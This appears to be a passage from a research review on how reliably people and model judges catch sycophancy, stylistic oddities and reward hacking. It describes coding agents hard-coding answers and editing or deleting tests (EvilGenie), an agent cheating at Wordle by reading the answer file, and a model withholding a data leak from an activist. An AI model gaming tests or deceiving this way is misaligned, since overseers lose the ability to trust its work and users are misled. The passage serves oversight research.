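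These answers aren't necessarily convincing errors, because a quarrel has no reference answer to check them against, and some participants may well have been in the right. But a developer who collected only the quality ratings would see an improvement and not the change in people's intentions.

The results also make it hard to blame sycophancy on a difference between paid raters and users, because the people who received the agreement liked it. The results don't show whether they would still like it after several weeks, since future use was measured only as a stated intention. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback suggests that they might not.

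### Too many of the same, or the wrong readers

Votes from different people can't show which explanation is right. Suppose an enthusiastic answer beats a plain one in 56 of 100 contests, each with a different voter. Every voter might slightly prefer enthusiasm, or 56 people might love it and 44 hate it. In the first case, complaints would suggest that people tire of a style they initially like. In the second, a large minority disliked the style from the start, which the average doesn't show. Researchers could tell these cases apart by having the same people make many choices and checking whether their preferences change.

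Preferences depend on what people ask for. Chatbot Arena voters usually favored a positive tone, but very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. An insulting answer would look bizarre to someone who had asked for advice.

The evidence that different groups of people want different things is weaker. Juzek and Ward note that most complaints about words like "delve" come from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South. But all their participants came from the Global South, so they can't compare them with people from the Global North. Earlier research hadn't confirmed the theory that these words are more common in the raters' own dialects. Juzek and Ward think the task may be responsible, because people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

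Bakshi and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much larger collection of votes. In data from 2025, votes between two models were more lopsided when their answers had similar wording and formatting. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor. Voters may focus on the few details that differ between similar answers, or their differing tastes may matter less when both answers share the same style. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations using Arena's data.

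Of the cases here, overused words best support the idea that the oddity appears only across many answers, because overuse is a matter of how often a word appears across them. Sycophancy differs because a single flattering answer can be excessive, though the person it flatters may still like it. Maverick could fit either explanation, since its long answers were repetitive as a group and individual answers may also have annoyed some people.

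Both explanations depend on what readers have seen before. OpenAI's testers had used earlier models, and the participants who avoided "nuanced" may have seen it too often elsewhere. None of these projects tested this directly. A direct test would show some people one answer from an optimized model and others 20, then ask both groups whether anything seemed strange. It would need the same comparison for the base model, because any model's answers start to look alike after a while.

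After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let testers' impressions block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them. In comments, users can describe problems that a thumbs-up can't convey, such as an answer that was pleasant to read but agreed with them too readily.

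## 2025 to 2026: human review of code and transcripts that game a test

Some of the faulty programs that Wen and colleagues' raters accepted had passed the raters' own tests. Coding models can also be trained on automatic tests instead of human ratings, and a model may then find a way to pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. The exploit is often easy to see in the code. If a program prints the expected answers from a stored list, anyone who reads that part will know it isn't a real solution, but someone who sees only that all the tests passed has no reason to suspect anything.

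Long transcripts have the same problem. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, playing the word game Wordle. The agent reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. The guesses look like ordinary play, but the step in which it opens the file reveals the cheating. The same output can therefore be bizarre to one reviewer and convincing to another, depending on which part each reads.

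### Hidden tests, model judges and 27 reviewed cases

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, some of its tests and the script that ran them. The agent could edit every file in the folder.

The researchers looked for hacking in three ways. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, to catch programs that worked only on the visible ones. They monitored the test files for changes. They also had language models classify each final program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic here is a shortcut that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general, such as always answering 0 when the input is large. People then reviewed 27 cases, most of them flagged by at least one of these methods.

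The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Agent | Legitimate, right | Legitimate, wrong | Heuristic | Hard-coded answers | Edited the tests | Deleted the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

Only five of these 435 attempts were clear hacks. On the other nine problems, the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers, and the agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts.

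Across all the problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the problem poorly. At least two of its programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so researchers who examine only passing programs would miss them.

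Most of the changes found by monitoring the test files were cleanup. Gemini deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both figures), always after its correct solution had passed. Once, it edited the script before its final run, which the researchers count as hacking even though the program it submitted was correct.

The model judges did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program from Codex or Claude and missed none of the hacks that people had confirmed. On the other problems, it made two false alarms and missed two hacks, though most of these four errors were debatable. In one of the false alarms, a program calculated its result, compared it with particular numbers, and printed the matching one digit for digit. The comparison was harmless because the program had already worked out the result and the tests demanded a different number of decimal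 places each time. But those lines looked like a list of stored answers, and a reviewer could learn that they weren't only by reading the rest of the program and the tests.

These error rates leave out any hack that no method flagged. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some unflagged programs and think they probably missed few hacks, but spot checks can easily miss rare hacks. If four hacks remained among the roughly 435 attempts outside the main review, reviewers would have to check more than half of those attempts at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Gabor and colleagues also can't have reviewed every heuristic, since Claude alone had 30 on the problems with sound tests.

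The reviewers also knew that most of these programs had been flagged. Their verdicts are good evidence about whether a flagged program was a hack, but they don't show whether the reviewers would have noticed the hack unprompted.

### Where the detectors' labels came from

Quan and colleagues tested model judges on a much larger collection. RH-Detect combines eleven public datasets of hacked and clean outputs and keeps their original labels. The main evaluation used six of these datasets, which differ in how the hacks were produced and who checked the labels.

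| Dataset | Examples | Did prompts elicit the hacks? | Who or what checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks) | 2,046 | Yes | Language model |
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 1,605 | Yes | None |
| TRACE (coding-agent transcripts) | 517 | Yes | People |
| MALT (software and research agents) | 419 | Some | People |
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles) | 334 | No | Fixed rule |
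| Matonski (computing tasks) | 100 | Yes | Language model |

People verified the labels in the two agent datasets, which supply fewer than one in five of the examples. For most of the other examples, a high score means that a detector agreed with labels that were checked by another model or not checked at all.

Each detector read the task and the output and estimated the probability of reward hacking. An estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean outputs. Qwen 3.5 Flash was about as accurate. GPT-5 Nano was right only 75.3% of the time and flagged 35.3% of clean outputs.

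The stronger detectors did much worse on the two datasets that people had verified. Gemini's accuracy fell from 95.9% on the other datasets to 82.5% on these two, and Qwen's fell from 96.1% to 80.2%. Much of the drop came from missed hacks. For the four strongest detectors with complete results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two datasets than on the others.

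This could be because the human-verified examples are long transcripts in which the exploit may be a single step. The other datasets may also make detectors look too good. If a model checked the labels, a detector may make the same mistakes as that model and be scored as correct. Quan and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations, because transcript length, type of hack and method of verification all vary together. The results may even understate the difficulty of long transcripts, because the researchers excluded any over 32,000 tokens, which removed more than a quarter of the MALT examples.

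Another of their experiments tested how much detection depends on finding the right lines. A model first quoted the most suspicious passages, and a detector then judged only those quotations. The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen hack would score higher than a randomly chosen clean output. For Qwen, this was 0.977 with the full text, 0.958 with passages it had chosen itself, and 0.879 with passages chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano. A person who reads only a model's excerpts probably also risks missing important evidence, much as Khan and colleagues' raters did when a consultant chose the quotes.

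### Would the maintainers merge it?

Reviewers who know a project well can find faults that its tests miss. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment with four people who maintain open-source software. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader counts a problem as solved if an agent's change passes a set of tests. The maintainers reviewed changes to three of these projects, written by agents using five models released from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. They couldn't run the tests, so METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader.

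The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. Some of that gap reflects how strict or inconsistent maintainers are, since they accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes METR gave them that the projects had already merged. Dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68% reduces the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

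The adjustment accounts for maintainers who reject good changes but not for maintainers who accept bad ones, so it may be too generous to the agents. It could also be too harsh, because the maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't fix the problem or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two mean the tests had passed a change that didn't work properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional faults in more of its passing changes. More of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about code quality.

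METR doesn't say that the agents were gaming the tests. The agents had one attempt at each problem and, unlike most human developers, couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments. The study shows that maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests. It can't show how many faults the maintainers missed, because nobody independently determined which changes worked. Being told that a change had passed may also have made them less likely to look for bugs.

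Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests require a function with a particular name, which a correct solution doesn't need, so many valid solutions fail. When METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the grader, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems, but METR hadn't chosen these changes at random.

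### Model judges of strange text

Developers might also use a model to judge whether outputs look strange, since people can't read them all. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write that models exploit patterns such as length, markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis for reward. They report that their remedy raises win rates, but win rates don't measure whether the emojis and stock phrases are gone.

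Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o look for such patterns. Using simulated raters, they studied a training method in which a detector reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to a more careful rater. After training, GPT-4o gave each batch of the models' answers two scores from 0 to 1. One was for artifacts such as odd punctuation, repeated words and nonsense, which a reader can notice in a single answer. The other was for templated style, such as the same opening in answer after answer, which is much easier to notice in a batch.

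The Llama models produced few artifacts, but GPT-4o flagged openings such as "Certainly" and formulaic closing offers of more information. Nearly every answer from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you".

The researchers also averaged the two scores, which loses this distinction. An average of 0.4 could come from fluent answers with a rigid template (0 and 0.8) or from moderate amounts of both faults. They kept the models close to their starting points, with a target KL divergence of 0.15. They acknowledge that very aggressive training may move models farther. That might produce more artifacts.

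Neither score measures honesty, since many of the templated Qwen answers were truthful and a deceptive answer could read normally. In one example, an activist asks whether her protest is well placed to make an impact. The model has been told that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against, but it doesn't mention the leak. It says she is doing a good job and mentions police patrols and counterprotesters, in wording that would not alert her.

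### How well the judges agree with people

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't compare GPT-4o's strangeness scores with people's ratings when they present them. The project also included an analysis of the model judge's agreement, which used a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if the two judges gave each verdict as often as they did, but independently of each other. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

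Correcting for chance can lower an agreement figure substantially. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. If two judges each split their verdicts evenly between two options, chance would produce only 50% agreement, and the same 85% would mean a kappa of 0.70.

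Raw agreement is most misleading when the thing to be detected is rare. If 5% of outputs are strange, a judge that never labels anything strange will agree with people 95% of the time and have a kappa of 0. GPT-5 misclassified five of the 308 programs in EvilGenie, which is 98% agreement, but labeling every program legitimate would have given about 96%. Its kappa was roughly 0.8, which is still good, but that figure assumes that the programs nobody reviewed were legitimate.

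### Hacks that only break the format

Validation also depends on which hacks people are asked to judge. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained a model to answer multiple-choice medical questions. The model was supposed to reason in a marked section and then give its answer. They targeted two hacks. In one, the model put only the answer in the reasoning section, for example that ketotifen eye drops were the best treatment for a man with itchy, watery eyes. In the other, it reasoned step by step but outside the marked section.

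The remedy subtracts points through two penalties. One compares the reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other counts the words before that section begins. Both people and language models verified the results.

Judgments about these two faults can't show whether raters detect reward hacking in general, because they depend mainly on whether the rater knows the required format. A rater who knows it can see at once that the reasoning is missing or in the wrong place. Otherwise, the rater might find nothing wrong with misplaced reasoning, since the reasoning itself may be sound.

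Tarek and Beheshti also describe a hack that would be much harder to detect, in which a model gets the right answer from statistical patterns in the question and then makes up a logical-looking justification. If the format is also correct, a rater who checks only the answer and format would approve it. To measure whether people can detect this, researchers would need a mix of answers with made-up justifications and honestly reasoned answers, and they would need to know already how the model reached each one. They would then ask raters to tell the two kinds apart without hints, and count both the fabrications raters missed and the honest answers they rejected.
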